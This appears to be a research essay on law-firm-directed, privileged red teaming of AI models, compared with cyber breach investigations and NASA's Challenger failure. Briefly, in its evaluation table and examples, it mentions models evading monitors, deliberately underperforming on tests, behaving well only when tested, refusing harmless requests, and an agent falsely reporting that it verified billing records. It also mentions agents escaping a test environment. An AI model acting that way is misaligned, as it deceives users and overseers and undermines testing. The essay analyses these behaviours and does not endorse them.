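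A lawyer who lets testers explore freely risks the client's confidentiality. Eichen and colleagues warn that privilege is harder to claim for tests of general performance "with no defined regulatory context", and that a company may weaken its claim if it routinely involves lawyers in testing that has no concrete legal aspect. ZwillGen's *How to Red Team Generative AI* (2024), a Luminos.Law note that carries the name of the firm's later owner, recommends a test plan "guided by liability analysis" and aimed at the harms likely to cause the greatest liability.

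### Crossing laws with uses

DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) gives the fuller account of how lawyers turn legal risks into prompts. In that account, the firm's lawyers first list the areas of law that could apply to the product. An assistant on a consumer goods website, for example, needs categories for consumer protection and product liability, but hardly any for insurance or financial services.

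The slides list sixteen categories. Eight apply in any industry: users' reliance on the system's safety and accuracy, intellectual property, privacy, negligence or recklessness, product defects, consumer protection, antitrust and unlawful discrimination. The other eight are fields with their own rules: medicine, law, finance, insurance, education, engineering, infrastructure and transport.

Lawyers and data scientists then draw up a second list, of what people will use the system for, and write prompts for each combination of a law and a use. DLA Piper illustrates this with a medical chatbot for the general public. It lists four legal areas (healthcare laws, medical licensing, product liability and negligence, and Food and Drug Administration rules) and five uses, such as asking about symptoms or treatment, which makes twenty combinations to test.

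To test licensing rules with a question about symptoms, the tester addresses the chatbot as her doctor and asks what a fever and headache might mean. If the chatbot answers as her doctor, it may be practising medicine without a licence. To test drug rules with a question about treatment, she asks about an eczema drug that is not yet on the market. An engineer checking for accuracy might pass both replies if the medical facts were right.

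Blair and colleagues compare the questioning to a deposition. The lawyer asks the same thing in several ways and follows up on anything the model reveals. She scores each reply from 1, for minimal risk, to 5, for critical risk, and writes down her reasons. The firm uses these scores and reasons to train a second AI model to grade replies, and a third model writes thousands of variations on the prompts that worked. Lawyers check a sample of the grader's scores and revise the scoring instructions where they disagree. The company's developers then receive the riskiest replies, add safeguards, and can repeat the test.

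The automated stage covers many more conversations than a few lawyers could, but the scores mainly measure legal exposure. A disturbing reply that breaks no law would probably get a low score, and the grader would score similar replies the same way thousands of times.

DLA Piper notes that the social harms that testers usually look for overlap only partly with legal harms, and it contrasts toxic language with unlawful discrimination. A chatbot that insults every customer equally is toxic, but it may not be discriminating against anyone. Blair and colleagues say the legal categories "need not replace" the usual ones, since a company may want to avoid some toxic speech that no law forbids.

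DLA Piper also tests for more than legal risk. Its *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes tests for reputational damage, in which lawyers got clients' chatbots to make political, social and brand-related statements that might have made headlines. These tests widen the threat model, but it is still based on risks to the client's legal position and reputation, so it can leave out harms that nobody would trace back to the company.

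### Sorting one developer's evaluations

Developers of the most capable models test for much stranger things than a wrong price. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages. The table below sorts its main safety evaluations by whether a specific legal duty or claim attaches to the behaviour. The classification is this report's own, not Anthropic's. It relies on general features of American law, and another lawyer would classify some of the evaluations differently.

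| What Anthropic evaluated | Legal duty or claim | Does it fit a legal test? |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Criminal law on child abuse material; product liability | Yes |
| Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | Negligence and product liability | Yes |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) | Privacy and data security law, if personal data leaks | Yes |
| Bias in answering questions | Discrimination law, if someone uses the answers to hire, lend or let | Doubtful |
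| Factual errors | Defamation or consumer protection, if the error harms someone | Doubtful |
| Election integrity | Some election laws, aimed mostly at whoever publishes the falsehood | Doubtful |
| Help with hacking and other malicious tasks | Criminal law for the user; unsettled for the developer | Doubtful |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Duties to assess the risk; a possible claim after an attack | Doubtful |
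| Misleading users | Contract or consumer protection, if a user loses money | Doubtful |
| Evading monitors, or deliberately underperforming on tests | Possibly duties to assess the risk | Doubtful |
| Political even-handedness | None in general, though a government contract may require it | No |
| Refusing harmless requests | None in general | No |
| Character traits | None | No |
| The model's own welfare | None | No |

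Three of the fourteen rows fit easily. Many of the doubtful ones depend on who uses the model and for what. Discrimination law, for example, concerns what an employer, lender or landlord did to a particular person, while a benchmark of stereotyped answers measures the model's general tendency. A retailer can list what customers will ask its chatbot, but Anthropic sells a model that people use for almost everything, so the list of uses, the second half of DLA Piper's method, has no natural end.

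With hacking and weapons, someone other than the developer usually causes the harm. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has plainly broken the law, but the developer's liability would depend on whether it could have foreseen the attack and how much the model contributed. Courts have had little chance to consider these questions. A lawyer could still justify a test by citing negligence, but such a broad purpose would weaken the claim to privilege.

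New laws give lawyers a reason to care about weapons and loss of control, even though nobody has yet been injured. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, both of which deal with severe risks. But American courts are unlikely to protect legally required tests from disclosure, so the tests for these dangers may still be left out of the confidential programme.

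A lawsuit can have a similar effect. California's complaint about the July attack on Hugging Face treats the escape of AI agents from a test environment as a public nuisance and unfair competition. Breaking into other people's computers was a crime long before that, but DLA Piper's sixteen categories from 2024 don't include a model doing it without being told to, because the firm was mostly thinking about chatbots. A list drawn from foreseeable lawsuits will tend to miss a new kind of failure until it has harmed somebody.

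OpenAI's tests divide in much the same way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes six evaluations for users under 18, on subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and eating disorders, and their legal relevance is obvious. OpenAI also measures what it calls metagaming, where the model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade or monitor it. Nobody can sue over that reasoning, but a careful lawyer would want to know about it, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the lawyers' own results are unreliable too.

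### Copied text and a hidden failure

Suppose testers find two faults in the same model. It reproduces several pages of a recent novel almost word for word when asked for a chapter. Also, when a customer asks it to move billing records to a new system and check that none are missing, the check crashes, but the model reports that it has moved and verified all of them.

The copied pages fit a legal scope of work almost perfectly. The novelist has a right to control copies of her book, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement if she registered the copyright in time. Someone has to judge whether the output is substantially similar to the original, a task Eichen and colleagues give as an example of work that needs a lawyer. Analysing any defences the developer may have, such as fair use, is also legal work. The report can include the claim, an estimate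 of the developer's legal exposure and a recommended filter.

The false report about the billing records is harder to match to a legal claim. If records are missing and the customer loses money, it might sue for breach of contract, but AI companies' terms often disclaim accuracy and limit what a customer can recover. It might also argue that the developer's advertising was deceptive, or sue for negligence, although American courts often reject negligence claims when the loss is purely financial. If no records are missing, the customer has no loss to sue over, even though the model behaved the same way.

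An engineer would worry about a model that conceals failed steps in either case. Developers use AI to write code, generate test prompts and grade the answers, so the concealment could corrupt the safety tests themselves. Anthropic measures this kind of dishonesty and reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

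A lawyer questioning the model in a chat window would probably miss the fault, because the model's account of its work looks normal. To find it, a tester has to set a real task, make one step fail on purpose and compare the log with what the model told the user. Trial lawyers catch false testimony in much the same way, by comparing it with documents. But someone first has to think of making a step fail, and no claim on the lawyers' list clearly suggests that test.

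The lawyer could justify the test by checking the company's advertising. If the company's website promises that the agent verifies its work, a false report of verification is evidence that the promise is misleading. This is a sensible solution, but a company that promised less would have less to test, even if its agent were just as deceptive.

### When legal tests add and when they replace

Whether lawyers narrow a company's testing depends on whether legal tests replace the ones its engineers would have run. A company that keeps its ordinary programme and pays separately for a legal one covers at least as many dangers as before. But if it cancels the ordinary programme, or takes the lawyers' fees out of that programme's budget, it may stop testing for many of the dangers in the lower part of the table.

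Privilege law gives companies some reason to keep a separate, ordinary red-teaming programme alongside the lawyers' one, because the lawyers' work is harder to keep privileged without it. DLA Piper also calls technical red teaming "equally important" and describes tests against malicious attacks as a foundation for the legal work.

Yet DLA Piper sells a package that could reduce the need for an ordinary testing programme. It has an alliance with Scale AI, a data and testing company, to combine legal and technical red teaming in a single engagement. Its October 2025 brochure, *Legal red teaming for retail companies*, advertises technical testing within the firm. The firm says there is a strong argument that privilege covers this testing, so a client can test and repair its system without creating "a potentially problematic regulatory or litigation record". After the repairs, the firm can run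 a final test for a regulator or the public.

A retailer that buys this package may see little reason to pay for another, and most of its threat model would then come from the lawyers. The package is hard to reconcile with Luminos.Law's advice to use separate teams and vendors. A client that follows that advice has to pay twice, and DLA Piper itself reports that many companies leave testing late and underfund it. It says executives ask for safe AI without providing enough money, and cites an IBM estimate that responsible AI would account for only 5.4 per cent of AI spending in 2025. DLA Piper sells testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the complaint is plausible.

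The leading developers, by contrast, run large ordinary evaluation programmes. Anthropic conducted most of its evaluations in-house and also used outside evaluators, whose findings contributed to its decision to release the model. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour. Lawyer-directed testing has therefore not replaced all ordinary testing. But a system card includes only the evaluations that the company chose to publish, so readers cannot use it to identify tests that the company moved to its lawyers or never ran.

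Lawyers probably also widen the range of problems a red team looks for. A chatbot can work exactly as designed and still expose the company to a lawsuit. Blair and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot for businesses that said landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance, though refusing them for that reason is illegal in the city. A tenant could lose a home because of that answer, but an engineer without legal training would have no reason to suspect it was wrong.

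According to its brochure for retailers, DLA Piper checks what a chatbot does when a customer reports a dangerous product or a child types in personal information. In tests for one very large retailer, the firm also looked at pricing errors and whether customers had a consistent way to report defects. These failures can affect people who use the product normally, whereas conventional red teams concentrate on hostile users. Even Anthropic's long list of evaluations has no heading for copyright, which would be near the top of most lawyers' lists.

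Engineers do not test especially broadly either. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-team prompts. Nineteen focused on single questions and answers, although many problems emerge only over a longer conversation. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the findings apply more to academic testers than to those at OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that engineers test for everything when comparing them with lawyers.

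Twenty of the 22, however, treated red teaming as exploration. They searched a huge space of possible prompts and cared about how much of it they had covered. The other two looked for content that fitted an existing definition of harm, which is closer to what the law firms do. Exploration is better for finding a failure that nobody has named, although someone still has to recognise the failure as a problem.

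Lawyers may well improve testing at a company about to sell its first chatbot, because the alternative could be a hurried check by a small technical team. At a frontier developer, the more realistic danger is that testing gradually narrows. When engineers notice an odd behaviour that neither programme covers, someone has to decide whether to study it. If every new test needs a legal justification, the company will tend to skip those without one.

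### Checklists and the meaning of compliance

A legal list can also change what companies regard as adequate testing. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but said little about how to prevent it. Employers created written policies, grievance procedures and special offices. Personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to comply, and other employers copied them. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges then began to treat having such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations subject to a law help determine what it requires.

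Conditions are similar in AI testing. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but no court has said how much red teaming is reasonable for a chatbot, and law firms are already selling standard procedures. If enough companies buy them, a defendant could argue that it followed normal practice by testing against a recognised list of legal risks. A judge who accepted this argument would make it harder to sue over a harm not on the list. Other companies would then have less reason to look for that harm.

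But confidentiality would hinder this process. An employer can show a judge its grievance procedure without much risk, but a company that relies on a privileged test to prove its good conduct may have to reveal the rest of the results. Edelman's theory therefore applies better to published testing policies, or to the final tests that DLA Piper offers for public reports, than to the confidential work that precedes them. Her evidence also comes from decades of employment law, while the commercial market for legal red teaming is only a few years old.

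Some evidence from inside AI companies shows testing being narrowed to fit an official list, though no American lawyers were involved. In *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li reported on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

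One interviewee, an outside expert, tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. The expert wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms. Another interviewee worked on a system that wrote comments on social media posts. Each member of the four-person team watched for a different set of keywords, and they discussed only the words they had been given.

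An engineer at an online retailer said that regulators were unlikely to single out the company, so it aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry. The engineer reasoned that only the least compliant company had to worry about the authorities, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. Ren and colleagues call the result "tunnel vision", in which testers deal with the harms that regulators or managers recognise and leave others unexamined.

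In a counterexample from the interviews, a company testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counsellor to help testers who showed signs of distress. The staff did not use a keyword list, and they saw this help as a duty to the people who were helping them.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and Chinese content rules differ greatly from American liability law. A keyword list is much cruder than DLA Piper's combination of laws and uses. Even so, when someone in authority supplies the list of harms and judges the work by it, testers in both settings probably work through the list without anyone asking what is missing. An engineering manager's list could have the same effect, but the manager can add an unusual item without endangering a claim of privilege.

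### How far frontier developers use the arrangement

The law firms' known clients are mostly companies that deploy a chatbot or assistant in their own business. By June 2024, Blair and colleagues had used or were using their method for four global brands, three of them among the 50 largest American companies by revenue. In 2025, DLA Piper mentioned a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and a company-wide office assistant. These clients generally adapt models that someone else built, so they have little reason to test whether a model can design a weapon or evade its monitors.

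Some law firms may also test systems closer to the frontier. ZwillGen says that Luminos.Law tested "some of the highest profile GenAI systems in the world" and could do so under privilege. Those systems might include models from leading developers or well-known products built on them. DLA Piper's *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center*, which advertises privileged testing as a packaged service, also mentions foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. The advertisement shows that the firm would welcome clients with such models, but it doesn't establish that the firm has any.

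Frontier developers have legal reasons to test, and their lawyers have very probably commissioned at least one privileged evaluation, particularly after a lawsuit. It is much less clear whether lawyers direct a few narrow exercises or have a say in the main testing programme. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the scope or budget of any such exercise, or the rules for deciding which tests go to the lawyers. The best evidence would be a developer's lists of planned tests from before and after its lawyers took charge, but no developer has released these.

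## What gets written down and who is told: evidence from cyber investigations

Lawyers have directed investigations of computer break-ins for much longer than they have directed tests of AI. Schwarcz and colleagues asked people involved in these investigations how lawyers' direction changes the work for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Their study provides the closest evidence of what happens to a technical investigation when lawyers want to keep its findings out of court, though it did not cover AI.

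An American company that discovers a break-in often calls its insurer's hotline, and a law firm usually answers. The lawyers then hire forensic investigators to work out how the intruders got in and what they took. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper that draws on the same interviews, found that four firms held 38 per cent of all law firms' relationships with cyber insurers. Interviewees used the term "breach mills" for some firms that handle thousands of break-ins a year.

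### Who took part

The researchers held 69 interviews by video call between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. They asked everyone in a given profession the same broad questions and followed up on the answers. According to the law review article, they took notes but recorded nothing, because early conversations suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or unwilling to take part. But Woods and colleagues say they recorded interviews when participants gave written consent. The discrepancy hardly affects the main findings, though some of the quotations were reconstructed from notes and may not be exact.

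Only 40 of the 69 interviews covered lawyers' advice in detail. The first 29 were mainly about insurance, so the total overstates the amount of evidence on confidentiality. The 40 were with 23 lawyers, seven investigators, six people from the insurance industry and four others. Much of the criticism of lawyers therefore comes from a few investigators.

The researchers covered the industry well. They spoke to people at 70 per cent of the law firms and 65 per cent of the investigation firms that worked with more than two insurers, and also approached large law firms outside the insurance business. But they did not count their invitations, so nobody can tell how many people declined or whether those who agreed had stronger opinions. They also left out companies' own general counsel, reasoning that they seldom specialise in break-ins. This is a serious gap for AI, because a developer's in-house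 lawyers probably have more say over its tests than any outside firm.

For each of the 23 lawyers, Schwarcz and colleagues coded answers to 24 questions, such as whether the lawyer discouraged reports or restricted IT staff's involvement. They then sent a summary of their findings to all participants, who suggested only minor changes. They acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it.

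### Investigations without a report

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were most likely to discourage reports. The investigators agreed that reports had become rarer. One said lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

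Many lawyers blamed the courts for the decline in written reports. They had been fairly sure they could keep reports confidential until a judge ordered Capital One to hand one over in 2020, and the Rutter's ruling a year later added to their doubts. One lawyer estimated that about 75 per cent of investigations had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and that fewer than 25 per cent now did. Another had told investigators not to write reports and had received none since the ruling. A third found it much easier to tell an opponent that no report existed than to fight over disclosing one.

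An article on JD Supra, which publishes lawyers' commentary, complained that some people had sold a lawyer's involvement as a way to "cloak an investigation in privilege" and were then surprised when judges disagreed.

The lawyers who stopped asking for reports gained a kind of confidentiality that does not depend on a judge, because a court cannot order a company to hand over a report that was never written. The customers who obtained Capital One's report may therefore have made it harder for victims of later breaches to obtain a similar one. Those victims can often still get the raw evidence, such as server logs and network diagrams, but they have to pay their own expert to explain it. The company's own staff also have trouble interpreting the evidence if they never heard the investigators' explanation.

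Nobody has counted how many investigations end without a report. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, interviewed Josephine Wolff and a co-author for *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, and wrote that Wolff put the share of break-ins without a report at up to 95 per cent (Baker 2022). The lawyers' answers suggest a lower figure. Both could be right, because a few high-volume firms handle many of the break-ins and were the most eager to avoid reports.

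### What lawyers edit and leave out

When lawyers do want a report, they usually help write it. Nearly all interviewees said lawyers and investigators drafted reports together, and one told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Several lawyers were especially anxious to keep recommendations out of the report. One gave the example of investigators who suggest nine fixes. The lawyers welcome the suggestions but don't want them in the report, because the client may adopt only three. If one of the other six would have stopped a later break-in, the report would help prove negligence. Recommending a fix in a red-team report creates the same risk. Some lawyers also feared that general security advice would make the investigation look like ordinary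 business and weaken the claim to privilege.

The worst cases were the least likely to be written up in a report. Lawyers were more willing to request one when intruders had got past good security, and less willing when the company's security was very poor, when it had responded badly or when they expected a lawsuit. One lawyer asked for a full report only if the break-in had affected nobody and the intruders had taken no personal information that the company would have to disclose. The lawyer explained that the client could then learn everything from the report because there was no risk that anyone outside would ever see it. Security staff who relied on the surviving reports would therefore learn less about the more damaging break-ins.

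Investigators described several practical problems with briefing clients orally instead of in writing. Some findings are too long to say aloud, and one investigator mentioned a list of 7,000 internet addresses that a client might need to block or allow. The employee who hears the briefing may leave before the company finishes the repairs, which can take years. Without a written recommendation from an outside expert, IT managers also have a weaker case when they ask executives to pay for better security. Skipping the written report can make the investigation itself worse, because investigators who have to write everything down are more likely to notice gaps and contradictions in what they found.

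Lawyers often replaced the report with something shorter, such as a bare timeline, a few slides or a legal memo of their own. Investigators complained that lawyers made mistakes or left things out when passing on technical advice, and compared the process to a game of "telephone".

### Scope, access and delay

Lawyers also decide how far an investigation goes. After the Capital One ruling, several began to define the investigators' tasks more precisely in the contract, to show that the work supported legal advice. Investigators said they were wary of suggesting tests the lawyers had not requested. One would tell the law firm if the work seemed to be going beyond the contract, but would leave the decision to the lawyers.

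Much of this caution is about money, because a forensic firm may work for the hacked company only once but hopes to work for the same law firm many times. One investigator's firm trained new case managers to pay more attention to the lawyer's wishes than to the client's. Another firm called the lawyer its client and the hacked company the "client's client". Schwarcz and colleagues give no example of a security flaw that investigators missed because they had kept quiet about a test, so the interviews show a motive for narrower investigations but not how much damage those investigations do.

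Most of the lawyers confined strategic discussions to a "control group" of the client's main decision-makers. They chose this limit to strengthen the claim to privilege, although *Upjohn* had rejected a similar one forty years earlier. If the investigators needed information from someone outside the group, that person joined the call, supplied it and then had to leave. The employees who knew the computer systems best therefore often missed the discussion of what had gone wrong.

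Some lawyers went further and told clients not to show the investigators' report to their own IT staff at all, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods's (2022) account of their early interviews.

Lawyers can also slow an investigation down. One investigator said that requests for information had to go to the lawyers, who then passed them to the client. Evidence could disappear in the meantime, because restarting a computer erases its working memory and many systems overwrite old logs. Lawyers caused further delay when they hired a new forensic firm to strengthen the claim to privilege, because the firm had to learn the network while the intruders might still be inside it.

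Most of the lawyers let investigators talk directly to IT staff about practical matters, such as getting access to a system or copying logs, and joined in when the discussion turned to security failings. Some also let investigators start work before everyone had agreed on the contract. According to Woods and colleagues, most lawyers accepted that working through them made investigations somewhat less efficient, while a minority thought they had streamlined the process enough to avoid this. The researchers did not measure how long any delays lasted.

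### The lawyers' case

The lawyers gave reasons for these practices other than fear of lawsuits. Many thought an oral briefing was enough, and most did not believe that clients were less likely to follow oral recommendations than written ones. They may be right about simple advice, such as requiring a second form of identification at login. But a sizeable minority disagreed. One preferred written recommendations because an oral briefing covered only about half of what was needed, and usually reached very few people. Another thought a judge would see the absence of a report or recommendations as an obvious attempt to hide information.

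Lawyers also pointed out that early theories are often wrong. In one case, intruders had taken over the IT director's computer, and the chief executive immediately concluded that they had entered the network through it. Timestamps later showed that the break-in had begun earlier. An email recording the first theory could have misled a jury, and perhaps the engineers as well. This is a good reason to label early findings as provisional or correct them later, but not to omit a report at the end, when the investigators know more.

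A third complaint was that forensic firms exaggerate to win more work. Some lawyers said that recommendations were often boilerplate or advertised the firm's other services, and that clients had sometimes already done what the firm recommended. One lawyer had seen a preliminary report in which a firm accused a client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance". The lawyers have a point, since a forensic firm that finds a serious problem can often sell the solution. But law firms that specialise in cyber break-ins have a commercial interest too. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that these firms protect their role leading investigations by stressing lawsuits and privilege.

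Lawyers bring other benefits: they advise on which customers and authorities the company must notify, and they can coordinate the investigators, the insurer and the public relations firm. Some also argued that new investigators are more honest than the company's regular security supplier, which might play down its own mistakes. Woods and colleagues conclude that lawyers make it harder for companies to learn from a break-in but, given these benefits, do not judge whether lawyers make the overall response better or worse.

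### Criticism and later evidence

Baker offered a friendly criticism of the method. He recalled Tracy Kidder's remark that when a house is being built, any two of the owner, architect and builder will complain about the third if left alone. He thought the researchers had produced the same effect, with the lawyers receiving most of the criticism. However, the lawyers themselves confirmed the most striking findings. Investigators might exaggerate how often lawyers forbid reports, but lawyers have little reason to say they do this if they don't.

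A more serious weakness is that Woods and colleagues did not compare similar break-ins with and without lawyers in charge. Companies often fail to learn from break-ins even when no lawyer interferes. The paper cites guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, which describes learning as one of the most important parts of responding to an incident and one of the most often skipped. It also cites earlier research in which companies failed to identify root causes or to tell everyone concerned. Some of the companies without a report might therefore not have commissioned one even without a lawyer. But the lawyer who went from mostly having reports to mostly not having them attributed the change to the Capital One ruling, which suggests that legal advice has an effect of its own.

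Practice in Britain is consistent with this. Daniel Woods told the technology news site The Stack that the extreme approach was much less common there because lawsuits over break-ins matter less, although some lawyers were trying to import the American model. In *I don’t think we’re there yet*, Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira interviewed 34 security practitioners about how organisations learn from cyber incidents. Their study covered such learning in general and was not meant to replicate the research on privilege, so it neither confirms nor contradicts that research.

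American lawyers may also be overestimating the danger. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and that only a small fraction of the lawsuits reach discovery. NetDiligence (2021), which publishes data on cyber insurance claims, drew on advice from two experienced lawyers and noted that anything harmful in a forensic report concerns whether the company met the standard of care, which is almost never decided before trial. If lawyers are overestimating the danger, many companies are giving up a useful document to avoid harm that rarely occurs.

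Courts have continued to order companies to hand over investigators' work. Greenwald (2025) counted nine such orders in the 12 cases since 2015 that he discussed in *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*. The companies that kept their material confidential had set up one stream of work for their lawyers and another to find and repair the breach. Yet none of the lawyers whom Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed had run a two-track investigation mainly to protect privilege, because they thought it was unnecessary and cost too much. One said that other lawyers had misread *Target*, because payment card industry rules had required Target to have a separate investigation anyway. A developer that follows the law firms' advice to run two testing programmes would be choosing a method that lawyers who specialise in breaches rarely found worth the money.

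More recent advice is mixed. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, Dissent (2025) reported that two Greenberg Traurig lawyers advised companies to assume that privilege will not cover their communications with a forensic firm. But Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response 10 Lessons Learned from Thousands of Breaches* also suggests that companies consider hiring investigators through their lawyers to help preserve privilege. Debevoise & Plimpton, which represented Capital One, now warns in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) that two-track investigations must be genuinely separate. Baker Donelson's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month 2025 How to Preserve Privilege in Cyber Investigations* (2025) describes a steady run of rulings against confidentiality, with *FirstEnergy* as an exception. If the Capital One ruling led lawyers to stop asking for reports, some might start again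 after *FirstEnergy*, but that ruling is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

### Testing before a break-in

The interview findings were different for precautions such as security assessments and penetration tests. Most lawyers took steps to keep this work confidential, such as adding a sentence about legal advice to the contract, but several doubted that a court would accept this. One told clients there was a good chance that privilege would not apply even if they went through a lawyer, and a 100 per cent chance that it would not if they didn't.

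Because they could not rely on privilege, some lawyers softened the reports. They particularly disliked pages of red labels and "high-risk" warnings, which one called a plaintiff's dream. Another removed dramatic language and deadlines that seemed unrealistic. Woods and colleagues concluded that lawyers usually made only "superficial tweaks" and did not change the technical outcome except in rare, extreme cases.

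| | Before a break-in | After a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company expect confidentiality? | Rarely | Sometimes, but lawyers have been less confident since Capital One |
| Does anyone write a report? | Usually, though lawyers may soften it or leave it as a draft | Often not |
| What happens to recommendations? | Lawyers may remove deadlines and alarming language | Lawyers often keep them out of writing |
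| Who chooses the specialists? | Usually the company | Often the lawyers |
| What is the nearest equivalent in AI? | Testing a model before release | Investigating harm that a model has caused |

A few of the examples were more serious. One lawyer responded to a terrible assessment by telling the specialists to leave it as a draft and not write a final report. Another said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. Such cases may be rare, but a company can't act on the worst findings if it never receives them.

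Still, almost all the interviewees thought that confidentiality had little effect on this kind of work. Schwarcz and colleagues accepted this, although they had suspected that the rules might discourage companies from testing at all. They reported a result that weakened their own argument, which makes the rest of the study more believable. But they had recruited people who specialise in responding to break-ins, and in-house lawyers would probably know more about routine tests. The evidence on precautions is therefore thinner than the evidence on what happens after a break-in.

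### How much of this applies to AI

Testing a model before release is more like an ordinary security assessment than an investigation of a break-in. The company still has time to fix any problems, and its lawyers usually cannot promise confidentiality. The study therefore suggests that lawyers will tone down the results of these tests but seldom suppress them.

Even mild editing can matter, though. If a tester rates a chatbot's advice on self-harm as critical and a lawyer replaces that word with a neutral description, a busy engineer may fix something less dangerous first, even though the failure rate is the same. But AI evaluations are often run by a program that sends thousands of prompts and stores every reply, so a lawyer can't prevent a written record by telling testers not to write a report. Engineers who can open those files may not need the report.

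There are also reasons to expect lawyers to interfere more with AI evaluations than the security interviews suggest. A security assessor usually designs her own tests and sends the lawyer the results, but in legal red teaming the lawyers help design the tests. Large AI developers are defending lawsuits that may well reach discovery, so their lawyers have more reason to be cautious than the lawyer of a company that suffers a minor break-in.

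The study's main findings are more relevant once an AI system has harmed someone. Suppose an AI agent that manages a hospital's appointments deletes several hundred of them. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, which tools it used and what it wrote before each step. If every request for this material has to go through a lawyer, the hospital's software may overwrite some of it before the investigators get it. If the investigators explain the cause only in a meeting, the engineers who train the next model may never learn what it was.

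Oral briefings would probably lose more information in AI than they do in cybersecurity. Many break-ins have familiar causes, such as a weak password or outdated software, and the remedy is easy to describe. But the exact reason an agent deleted the appointments may be unknown, and an engineer trying to find it needs the full sequence of events. Several hundred transcripts, like 7,000 internet addresses, are impractical to read aloud.

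Leading AI developers have an advantage over most hacked companies because they employ people who know their models better than any consultant does, whereas a small retailer has to rely on outside investigators to understand its own network. A developer's lawyers would find it hard to exclude these experts from an investigation, because nobody else could carry it out. Developers also keep at least some records of what goes wrong. OpenAI must have done so to acknowledge the loss-of-control incidents that California describes, but the number of incidents does not show how well OpenAI explained each one or which of its engineers read the explanation.

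In AI, tests before an incident are also harder to separate from investigations afterwards. Developers release new models every few months, often while people are suing them over old ones. When OpenAI tests a new model for the manipulative behaviour alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits, it is both preparing a release and investigating a problem that has allegedly hurt people. That strengthens its lawyers' claim to privilege and gives them more reason to control what the testers write. Lawyers may therefore encourage more testing for harms that people can sue over, but leave engineers with a poorer record of the results.

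## How warnings reach engineers, or fail to

A warning can fail to reach the engineers who need it even when nobody is withholding it. So if a company hands its tests to lawyers and then loses track of the findings, it might have lost track of them anyway. Two unusually well-documented disasters help separate the causes. Lawyers had no real part in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but they contributed considerably to General Motors' failure to recall cars with a deadly ignition switch for about a decade. Even there, legal confidentiality explains less of the failure than one might expect.

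### Structural secrecy at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA managers' supposed safety violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she told Times Higher Education for *Risk in the rules*. She had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to the schedule. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how engineers and managers came, flight by flight, to accept damage that the design had never allowed for, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Structural secrecy, her term for how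 an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing what others in it know, helped it continue.

The problem began with the division of labour. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center knew the O-rings well. Officials elsewhere were responsible for the whole shuttle, with its thousands of other parts, so they relied on the specialists to tell them what mattered.

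Specialised language made the danger harder for outsiders to see. NASA formally classed a hazard as an "acceptable risk" once engineers had analysed it and justified flying with it, and many components had that label. Insiders understood the phrase to mean that someone had done the analysis, so it did not make the O-rings seem more worrying than the other components with the label. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that even the presidential commission that investigated the accident misunderstood the terms NASA managers used.

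Warnings also lost detail as they were summarized for senior officials. Before each flight, engineers presented their problems at a Flight Readiness Review, which had four levels. Each higher level covered more components and had less time for each. Specialists at the bottom discussed how deeply the gas had eaten into the rubber O-rings, while officials at the top mostly heard that the engineers understood the erosion and thought it safe to fly. Senior officials did get a detailed briefing on the O-rings in August 1985, but it concluded that flights could continue.

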